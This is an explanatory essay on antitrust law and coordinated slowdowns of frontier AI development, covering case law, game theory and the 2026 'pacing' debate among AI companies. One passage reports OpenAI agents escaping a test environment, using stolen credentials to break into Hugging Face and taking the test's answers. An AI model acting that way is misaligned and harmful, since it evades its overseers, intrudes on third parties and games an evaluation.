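# Could a government use antitrust law to keep AI developers racing? The hypothesis, the evidence and the risks of state intervention

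## Antitrust law and the 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, protects competition among firms on the theory that buyers do better when sellers have to outdo one another. It forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to make less than they otherwise would. In 2026 this prohibition, more than a century old, conflicted with a proposal from the AI industry. The heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, said publicly that AI development should slow down. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the US government to relax antitrust law just enough for rivals to discuss safety together.

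That conflict may give a government a way to keep AI developers racing. A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among developers to delay, limit or pause the development or release of more capable models. If antitrust law punishes such agreements, officials who want AI to advance as fast as possible can keep the companies racing by enforcing existing law, without a new law or a subsidy. How much they could achieve depends first on what the law forbids and who may enforce it.

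### The main rules

Most US antitrust cases rest on one of three provisions, two in the Sherman Act of 1890 and one in the Clayton Act of 1914.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only where two or more independent parties have agreed on something. The agreement does not have to be written, and a jury can infer one from what the parties said and did. But a company that decides by itself to make less, or to release a product a year late, does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals happen to do the same.

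Read literally, Section 1 would ban ordinary commerce, because every contract restricts at least one of its parties. Since 1911, the Supreme Court has therefore read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judges have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge five dollars a loaf, proof of the agreement is enough to establish the violation. A judge will not consider evidence that five dollars is a fair price or that a price war would have ruined both shops. The result is the same if the bakers instead agree that neither will bake more than 200 loaves a day, because a shortage of bread also pushes up the price. Lawyers call this second agreement an output restriction, which means an agreement among competitors to produce, develop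 or sell less than they would if they were competing.

Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. For example, a dozen independent hardware shops might form a buying group to get bulk discounts from suppliers. A large enough group could put undue pressure on suppliers or harm a shop that it refused to admit, but more likely it lets small shops match a big chain's prices. The plaintiff must first show real harm to competition in a defined market. The shops must then show a benefit to competition. Even if they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Defendants win most cases decided under the rule of reason, so the judge's initial choice of which rule to apply matters a great deal.

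Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, and a firm can violate it acting alone. A firm may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won by having the better product. It breaks the law if it wins or keeps monopoly power by shutting rivals out, as a dominant bakery would if it made the local flour mill promise not to supply newcomers.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Because of the word "may", the government can block a deal based on predicted harm. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal authorities and wait before completing it.

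The 2026 dispute is mostly about Section 1, because it concerns what rival developers may agree on. The other two provisions affect the pace of AI less directly, by influencing how many developers there are and what tactics the largest may use against the rest.

### Who can bring a case

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts, and it alone can bring federal criminal charges under them. It mostly reserves those charges for clear-cut cartels. A company can be fined up to $100 million, or more in some circumstances, and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings only civil cases. It shares the review of mergers with the Justice Department and pursues other anticompetitive conduct under its own statute, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue under the federal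 statutes on behalf of their residents, and most can also use their own states' antitrust laws.

Any person or business that has lost money through an antitrust violation can also sue, and a winner collects three times the loss, plus lawyers' fees. Customers with small losses can combine their claims in a class action. If an illegal agreement cost ten million subscribers $60 each, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion. Each member of the agreement is liable for the whole amount and cannot make the others contribute, so a company that played a minor part may end up paying the full award.

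Even if the Justice Department decides not to challenge an agreement, a state attorney general or a group of customers can still sue over it. Protecting the agreement from every possible plaintiff requires an act of Congress or a power that Congress has already given to the executive branch.

### The racing dynamic

Any company is free to slow down alone. The usual explanation for why companies would want to slow down together is that they face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each does better for itself by continuing at full speed. In AI the result is a racing dynamic, in which each developer goes faster than it would choose to if its rivals were bound to the same pace.

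This can be shown with two imaginary developers, A and B, each of which can slow down or race. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for a company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger from systems that nobody has had time to make safe.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

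If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, because racing puts A ahead of a slower rival. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing, because by slowing A would lose its place in the market and hardly reduce the danger while B kept racing. So A races in either case. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each, although both would rather have the 3 they could get by both slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

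A binding agreement would change the outcome. If the two companies sign a contract under which whoever races pays a penalty worth 2, racing against a slow rival brings 4 minus 2, which is less than the 3 from slowing, so the joint slowdown holds. But antitrust liability can keep the companies racing without a government order to go faster. If signing exposes each company to expected damages worth more than 1, a joint slowdown brings each less than the 2 it gets when both race, and neither will sign.

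The numbers in the table may be too pessimistic. A developer that seriously fears a catastrophe might see little point in winning the race, and value racing against a slow rival at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then slow down willingly if it was sure the other company had too, but it still would not slow down alone. The two companies would then need reliable evidence of each other's conduct more than a penalty, and outside inspection is probably easier to reconcile with antitrust law than a contract to slow down.

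This table fits the two bakeries equally well. If "slow" becomes "charge five dollars" and "race" becomes "undercut", it describes an ordinary price cartel, in which both bakers gain from restraint, each is tempted to cheat, and a binding agreement would solve their problem. Antitrust law exists to keep them in the bottom right-hand corner because that outcome benefits customers, who do not appear in the table. The case for treating AI differently is that the public, which is also missing from the table, would gain from restraint too, since it would bear most of the harm if a dangerous system got loose. The strength of that case depends on how dangerous fast development is, which cannot be determined from the companies' payoffs. Some critics also doubt the industry's motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call its request for an antitrust exemption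 a ruse.

Researchers had described how a joint slowdown might work before the companies' leaders took up the idea. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers learn of the result and pause too. A developer that stops work on its own failed model is making a decision about its own product, so the legal problem arises when its rivals also stop because they have agreed to.

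### The letter of July 2026

A series of disclosures in the spring and summer of 2026 brought this topic from researchers to the AI industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the sequence. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

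The incident that seems to have frightened people most became public on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one newly released and the other a research prototype, escaped while taking a cybersecurity test. They found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

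A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures within about a day and soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. They worried that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

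This statement, from people who work at AI companies, describes the situation in the payoff table. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment under the letter that going slower would help, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Such statements are good evidence of how the signatories see their position, but weaker evidence that the companies would keep to a slowdown, because in the table each company does best when the others slow down and it does not.

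The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding everyone to the same rules at the same time. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

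The letter raised few antitrust problems on its face, because it bound nobody and left the next step to the government. But one signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Section 1 begins to matter when developers coordinate privately in this way.

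### The September exchange

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with human intentions than the agents in that incident, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

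He used "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He also explained why he had not backed a pause in 2023, when others were calling for one. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have been of little use. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he thought that even a year or two more could greatly reduce the risk.

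The plan has three steps, and antitrust law bears on them very differently:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else. A company that opens its own doors has agreed on nothing with its rivals.
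- *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Here competitors would be agreeing with one another about how fast to develop their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of this were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance. This is diplomacy, and Section 1 has little to do with it.

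Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is the appeal of the top left-hand corner of the table, where nobody loses ground to a rival. But a promise among competitors that none will gain on the others would make a competition lawyer uneasy, because it closely resembles the bakers' agreement on 200 loaves.

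He saw the difficulty himself. In passages that Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions among the companies "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety ...". A waiver of this kind is a narrow form of antitrust exemption, a law or official decision that shields specified cooperation from antitrust liability. On its wording the request covers talk. An actual agreement to limit the rate of progress, which is what democratic coordination aims at, might well need broader protection, and the quoted passages leave open who would grant the waiver and whether it would stop states and private plaintiffs from suing. (He returned to the role of government in November with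 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation.)

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also called the embedded evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same, and added that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded in agreement that day, Huamani reports. Within hours, the leaders of four companies that compete for the same customers had publicly endorsed a slower pace, and two of those companies had promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms.

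These endorsements varied in how specific they were. OpenAI made a concrete promise about evaluators, but it concerned inspection, which does not by itself limit any company's output. Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to nothing in particular. None of the replies set a speed limit, a date or a penalty for going faster. Anyone alleging an agreement on pace would have to infer it from a handful of public posts.

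By 14 September, Altman had said that shifting focus towards safety would have a downside but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He also wrote that "pacing" did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But in a passage that Huamani quotes, he said OpenAI needed neither an antitrust exemption nor a new law before it could start on "the work of providing this confidence".

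That sentence could mean two things, which the law treats very differently. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would decide on its own safety work and do it at its own pace, which has never required anyone's permission. The phrase about "providing this confidence" best fits this reading. Or he may have meant that the companies could start coordinating immediately and leave the legal question for later, without the protection Amodei had asked for two days before. Four subscribers who sued the companies that week adopted the second reading, and Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint includes both men's remarks about the exemption.

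## What it would mean to use antitrust to keep developers racing

A government uses antitrust to favour racing when it starts, times, threatens or withholds enforcement in order to keep developers competing on speed, and the law's ordinary aims would not have led it to the same choice. The subscribers' lawsuit may discourage the companies from slowing down together, but it doesn't meet this definition because no official chose to bring it.

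Those ordinary aims are to protect customers from the effects of weak competition. Suppose five developers secretly agreed to hold back their new models so they could keep charging for the old ones. Any competent agency would take them to court. The case would fall outside the definition even if the official in charge also wanted American AI to stay ahead of China's, because the agency would have acted anyway. National security can also matter in ordinary competition analysis. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats it as relevant where it changes the competitive conditions an authority has to assess, but not as a separate aim.

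Innovation makes the definition harder to apply because antitrust law already treats faster innovation as a benefit to customers. An official who sues to keep AI advancing may only be following the usual doctrine. One check is to imagine the same conduct in an industry where speed has no strategic value. If the agency would have sued dishwasher makers just as quickly, on the same evidence, for agreeing to delay a better dishwasher, then ordinary antitrust aims can explain the AI case too.

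The definition includes threats because a threat can work without a lawsuit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are legally unfounded. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when firms avoid lawful conduct because they fear an investigation or a suit. In guidelines that applied until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC warned that a perception of hostility could deter useful collaborations. An official who wants developers to keep racing may therefore only need to leave the law unclear.

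### Side effect, welcome effect and purpose

Antitrust enforcement can unintentionally speed up AI development. If an agency split a large developer in two because of how it sold cloud computing, the two resulting companies might race each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* describes antitrust law as neither intended nor appropriate for dealing with national security, but warns that remedies imposed on AI companies could still have unplanned security consequences.

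Officials may also welcome the speed. Gail Slater, speaking as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that antitrust law could foster AI innovation, partly by creating fair conditions for start-ups, the Dallas Express reports. Ganesh Sitaraman argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that failing to enforce the law against big technology companies reduces competition, and so reduces innovation at a time of rivalry between great powers. Both would presumably favour much the same cases even without a foreign rival, because they think concentrated markets are bad for customers.

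The hypothesis is about enforcement that officials choose in order to keep AI development fast. O'Keefe (2020), in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, draws a similar line for national security. He sees nothing wrong with prosecutors using their limited resources to look harder at conduct that harms both customers and the country's security. His test is whether security overrides the economic analysis of a case. An agency with enough lawyers for only one of two equally strong cases might pick the one against an AI slowdown because it wants faster development. That would be a weak instance of the hypothesis, since the wish for speed would affect which case the agency brought but not how strong that case was.

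The hypothesis also differs from lax enforcement. An agency that brings few cases because it is short of money, or because it distrusts antitrust in general, is not trying to affect the pace of AI. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* comes closer to the hypothesis because it gives innovation as the reason for holding back. It orders a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that they do not rest on theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. But the FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust, and dropping an investigation may let one company move faster without keeping it in competition with others.

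Subsidies and government contracts are more familiar ways to speed up an industry. They are forms of industrial policy, which is government action to build up particular industries or technologies. They cost the government far more than antitrust enforcement does, and a company can turn them down.

### Five invented cases

Suppose first that customers bring a class action against a joint slowdown. This falls outside the definition because private plaintiffs decided to sue, but the government could join in later. When the FTC sued the chip designer Qualcomm, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting Qualcomm, which O'Keefe calls an extraordinary move. It argued that the injunction the FTC had won would reduce Qualcomm's research spending and the country's ability to compete in 5G. In an AI case, the government could file a similar brief supporting the customers, arguing that a slowdown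 would make the United States lose its lead. That would fit the definition if the usual analysis favoured the companies.

In another case, an agency head announces that the agency will investigate any joint slowdown, although no developer has agreed to one. Agencies often warn industries against cartels, so the announcement proves little by itself. It would be more suspicious if it extended to shared safety tests, which limit nobody's output. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports a real parallel. Three days after Amodei asked for his waiver, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He said this was his personal opinion. Antitrust officials commonly worry that large companies will use regulation against smaller rivals, so the remark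 is poor evidence that he wanted developers to keep racing.

Blocking a merger between two leading developers would keep both in the race, but an official with no interest in AI's pace would probably block it too, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act is meant for mergers between close competitors. Officials would be using antitrust to keep developers racing if their agency's economists found no harm to customers and they blocked the deal because the merged company planned to spend a year on safety before releasing anything.

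Now suppose the economists do find harm, but officials clear the merger so that the combined company can outpace a Chinese rival. The government is then creating a national champion, a firm it protects or promotes to help it compete with foreign ones. The decision departs from the law's ordinary aims, and it fits the definition if speed was the reason, even though it leaves fewer developers at home. It does not fit if officials only wanted to protect jobs or a domestic supplier. Slater attacked the reasoning behind such approvals in a speech that PYMNTS covered, saying that "national champions are too often national chokepoints."

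These two merger cases expose a weakness in the hypothesis. If blocking a merger and clearing one can both count as support, someone determined to find a racing policy will find one in any merger decision. The main protection against this is the requirement that ordinary aims would have led to a different choice.

The last case is a government that exempts joint data centres from antitrust liability but refuses to exempt a joint pause. This need not show favouritism towards speed, because data centres let companies produce more and a pause makes them produce less, a difference that has always mattered in antitrust law. A better comparison would be between data centres and joint safety research, since neither need reduce output. Exempting the first but not the second would be harder to justify. In the real dispute, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*,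 AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration's stated objection is again a conventional one, since a "moat" in business slang is whatever keeps competitors out.

### Earlier statements of the worry

Most earlier writing on AI governance treats antitrust as an unintended obstacle to cooperation, one that could arise even if no official wanted developers to race. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposed that companies and governments share control of powerful systems to reduce the pressure to race, and noted that this might be hard within "the letter and spirit of antitrust laws". Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, saw a similar problem even for cooperation that only helps companies prove their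 claims about safety. Hua and Belfield (2021) devoted *AI & Antitrust* to the conflict and described it as underexplored.

Allan Dafoe came closer to the idea of antitrust as a policy tool. His 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, mentions European rulings against Apple and Google among the ways countries try to win a larger share of the profits from AI and build up national champions. But that passage is about which countries profit, and Dafoe discusses the dangers of racing separately.

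O'Keefe's paper is the closest predecessor. He worried that the US government might threaten companies with antitrust enforcement to advance unrelated national security goals, and pointed out that such a threat works only if the government would otherwise have tolerated the conduct. The second half of the definition above is based on the same reasoning.

He then found eleven episodes, from 1916 to 2015, in which national security had influenced antitrust enforcement, and sorted them in two ways. A case was "active" if the government sued or threatened to sue, and "passive" if it held back. It was "direct" if the conduct that raised the antitrust problem also worried security officials, and "indirect" if the government was using the case to influence something else. In his example of an indirect case, a company that sells both guns and butter wants to buy another butter seller, and the government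 uses the merger review to get cheaper guns. He found only one episode in which the government had taken a tougher line to serve an unrelated goal, a suit against the United Fruit Company in the 1950s.

That record is less reassuring for AI than it looks. If officials attacked a joint slowdown because they wanted speed, the slowdown would be both the antitrust problem and the thing they wanted to stop, so the case would be direct. O'Keefe classes six of his eleven episodes as direct and at least partly active. In most of those six, security and economic considerations favored the same course, so they are not clear examples of abuse. But they show how easily officials can have a second motive for a case that the law supports anyway. O'Keefe stresses that his sample is small and that he may have missed cases.

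### The argument in four premises

The hypothesis rests on four premises. The claim that a government *could* use antitrust in this way needs less support than the claim that it *is likely to*.

| Premise | Does "could" need it? | Does "is likely to" need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law reaches joint slowdowns and the structure of the market | Yes | Yes |
| More rivalry makes AI development faster and more dangerous | Only the part about speed | Only the part about speed |
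| Officials have reasons to want speed | No | Yes |
| Officials can direct enforcement despite courts and other checks | Yes, but a credible threat may be enough | Yes, and often enough to be worth attempting |

Neither column includes the danger of faster development, because a government could keep developers racing whether or not racing was harmful. The danger matters when deciding whether to object to the policy. If rivalry made companies work faster without making them less careful, the hypothesis could be true and the policy harmless.

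The claim that the policy is likely also depends on two assumptions that the table leaves out. The first is that developers are willing to slow down together if the law lets them, since otherwise officials would have nothing to prevent. The second is that officials find antitrust more useful than the alternatives, or at least worth adding to them. A government that can offer contracts, land and electricity may not bother with a lawsuit that takes years and that a judge may throw out.

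### How to tell purpose from side effect

Officials rarely announce that they have bent the law, so an outsider has to infer their purpose from four sorts of evidence.

Internal documents are the most direct evidence. A memo that concedes a pause would not hurt customers, but recommends suing because the pause would help China, would come close to proof, though a passing mention of China would not. Finding no memo would mean little because, as O'Keefe notes, sensitive cases may leave no record that a researcher can easily find.

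Timing can help reveal an agency's motive. An agency that opens an investigation a week after developers announce a joint pause may just be responding to the announcement. The timing would be more revealing if the agency revived an old, unrelated complaint that week, or dropped its case as soon as the companies went back to training larger models. In the United Fruit case, the Justice Department began its prosecution for ordinary economic reasons, but foreign policy determined when the case went ahead. The department suspended it to protect the company's interests in Guatemala and resumed it when Washington no longer wanted to appear lenient.

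Selective enforcement means choosing whom to pursue for reasons other than the merits, and unequal treatment of similar cases is evidence of it. The cases compared here have to involve roughly equal harm to competition but different effects on the speed of development. For example, developers might agree not to hire one another's researchers, which holds down pay but need not delay any model. An agency that ignored that agreement while pursuing an agreement to pause development on weaker evidence would have trouble justifying its choice by the ordinary aims of antitrust law.

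The remaining sign is a decision that departs from staff advice. Career lawyers and economists usually study a case before political appointees decide it, and their recommendation is a fair guide to what ordinary analysis would conclude. But appointees may overrule them for legitimate reasons. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward has said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Overruling staff is therefore much stronger evidence when one of the other signs is also present. All four tests can be applied to the department's 2019 investigation of carmakers that had accepted stricter emissions limits than the White House wanted.

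## Whether antitrust law forbids developers to slow down together

A plaintiff challenging a joint slowdown must prove that the developers had an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so lawyers must reason from older cases involving telephone companies, college football and engineers.

### Proof of an agreement

If four developers each postpone a release in the same month, they may have agreed to do so, or each may have decided independently after seeing the same alarming test results. It is legal for rivals to do the same thing without an agreement, which lawyers call parallel conduct.

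In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement between competitors plausible. Customers had sued the regional telephone companies because none of them had seriously tried to win business in a neighbour's territory, which the customers took as a sign of a pact. The justices dismissed the case, as they thought each company had its own reasons to stay out of its neighbours' territories. The customers had also quoted one chief executive, who told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right", but the justices did not think the remark suggested a conspiracy.

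Plaintiffs get past this obstacle with additional evidence, such as private meetings shortly before the rivals changed course, or a decision that would have hurt a company's own interests unless it knew the others would do the same. AI developers have made the second kind easier to argue by saying publicly that they cannot slow down unless the others do too. If several did slow down at once, a plaintiff could ask what assurances they had given one another.

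Rivals can also conspire without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients, asking them to impose a minimum ticket price on cheaper cinemas that showed the films later. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if they all joined. They went along with it, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy. An essay on a public website also reaches every rival at once, but a plaintiff in an AI case would have to show that the developers acted on it, as the distributors acted on the letter.

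### Output restrictions and the per se rule

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the judge has to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the leading case on output restrictions, the Supreme Court wrote that price-fixing and output limits among competitors are ordinarily illegal per se. The case concerned a limit that the governing body of US college sport had set on televised football games. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a judge agreed, the developers could not defend the pause by explaining why they had paused.

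But the justices didn't apply the per se rule to the football limit. Teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules, so the Court used the rule of reason, and the NCAA still lost. In his 2025 paper, Felstead draws two possible exceptions from the case. Judges may decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless rivals restrained one another. The Court relied only on the second, which helps AI developers little because one company can build a frontier model alone.

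The developers' better argument is that judges have never dealt with a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The Supreme Court has said that judges should condemn a practice outright only after considerable experience with it. The developers might still lose. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, and it rejected judges' inexperience with the health-care industry as a reason to spare them. A judge could likewise see an AI pause as an ordinary output limit in a new industry.

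The developers could also argue that a pause limits improvement, not output, since customers could still buy as much of the current model as they liked. This argument is unlikely to defeat a Section 1 claim, because an agreement to withhold better products also harms customers, but it might keep a court from applying the per se rule. The Justice Department's closest precedent, a case against carmakers over delayed pollution controls, ended in a settlement, so the judge never decided which rule applied.

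### The engineers' safety defence

If the developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they could offer justifications for their agreement, but their main one might not count. The obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the federal government challenged a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen them for the job. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, resulting in dangerous buildings and bridges.

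The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally improves goods and services, including their safety. A judge could therefore consider how a restraint affects competition, but not whether competition was bad for a particular industry. An industry that believed competition was bad for it had to ask Congress for an exemption. The society's argument from free speech and the right of association also failed, according to MTSU's encyclopedia article *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

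The argument for a joint AI slowdown closely resembles the engineers' argument. The society said competing on price made engineers careless, and developers now say competing on speed leaves them too little time to be careful. The precedent is old but still in force. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court again refused to relax the Sherman Act for a defendant that said its restraints served important social aims.

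### One pause in three versions

A pause's design affects its legal risk. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing is a good test case because they described several ways to organise it, and Felstead has analysed each.

Suppose developer A's new model fails a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Under the scheme, A stops work on that model and any like it, and publishes none of the related research. Developers B and C do the same with their similar models, even though those have not failed a test. All three resume work once they have investigated the danger, added safeguards and met certain safety thresholds.

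In the voluntary version, nobody promises anything. If B and C stop, it is because they are worried or because the public expects it. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, but also little chance of success. He points out that no developer paused in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause and gathered tens of thousands of signatures. That is only one appeal, and it did not follow a failed test, so it may understate what developers would do after one.

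In the shared-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to stop certain work whenever the auditor reports a failure, whether the failed model is its own or another developer's. Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason. But A's failure would still delay B's product, and separate contracts offer little protection. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), several toy makers had each promised the retailer not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs, and each had promised because its rivals were doing the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had, in effect, agreed with one another. B and C would be in a similar position if each signed with the auditor only because the other did.

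In the formal version, the developers sign a contract to pay for outside tests, report failures to one another and pause when any party's model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule.

| | Voluntary | Shared auditor | Formal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What B has promised** | Nothing | The auditor has B's promise to stop after any developer's failure | A and C have B's promise to stop after any developer's failure |
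| **Why B expects C to stop** | Public pressure | C has made the same promise, and the auditor checks | C has signed the contract, and B can enforce it |
| **Proof of an agreement** | A plaintiff would have to infer one | Matching contracts | The contract itself |
| **Likely treatment** | Legal if each company really decides alone | Uncertain, with a fair argument for the rule of reason | Probably per se illegal |

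The underlying problem, as Felstead points out, is that a plaintiff would prove the existence and terms of an agreement using the same things that make a pause hold: commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating.

Verification alone carries less antitrust risk than penalties or promises to stop, which directly restrict what a company may do. An auditor could publish every test result and leave each developer to decide how to respond. Some risk would remain, because news of a rival's delay is commercially valuable and a court might infer an agreement if every developer always stopped at once. Published results also would not restrain a developer that would rather win the race. Penalties might, but they are the feature antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

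In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. Assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and the arrangement might then become an agreement to restrict output.

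### How developers could defend themselves

Developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on a safety standard instead of a pause. For example, they could agree not to release a model until it passes a test for dangerous capabilities published by an independent body. That would still be an agreement not to sell something, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that any product standard implicitly involves one. But the Court also thought that standards could greatly benefit competition, and lower courts usually judge them under the rule of reason.

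But the Court upheld a verdict against the defendant in *Allied Tube*, a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A private fire-safety association had been considering whether to allow plastic conduit in its model building code. Makers of steel conduit paid for 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by four votes. The Court said standards deserve lenient treatment when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it. An AI standard that the leading developers wrote for themselves, with tests only they could afford, would be hard to defend on those terms.

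A release standard also leaves more room for competition than Alaga and Schuett's pause. Under the standard, B can release its model as soon as the model passes the tests, so if B is better than A at making models safe, it gets to market first. Under the pause, A's failure holds B back however careful B has been. The standard is therefore much easier to justify under the rule of reason, though it would slow development only as much as the tests did.

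A federal statute helps a little by guaranteeing the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. Felstead suggests that lawyers might explore whether a shared auditor could qualify. But the protection does not extend to the participating companies, which are the more likely defendants.

Courts are also more lenient towards a restraint that is a minor but necessary part of a useful joint project. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. If they did the same with unreleased models, each might promise not to release its model until the other had tested it for two weeks. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the promise, because the testing could not work without it. The court would be much less lenient if the delay lasted six months and little testing took place.

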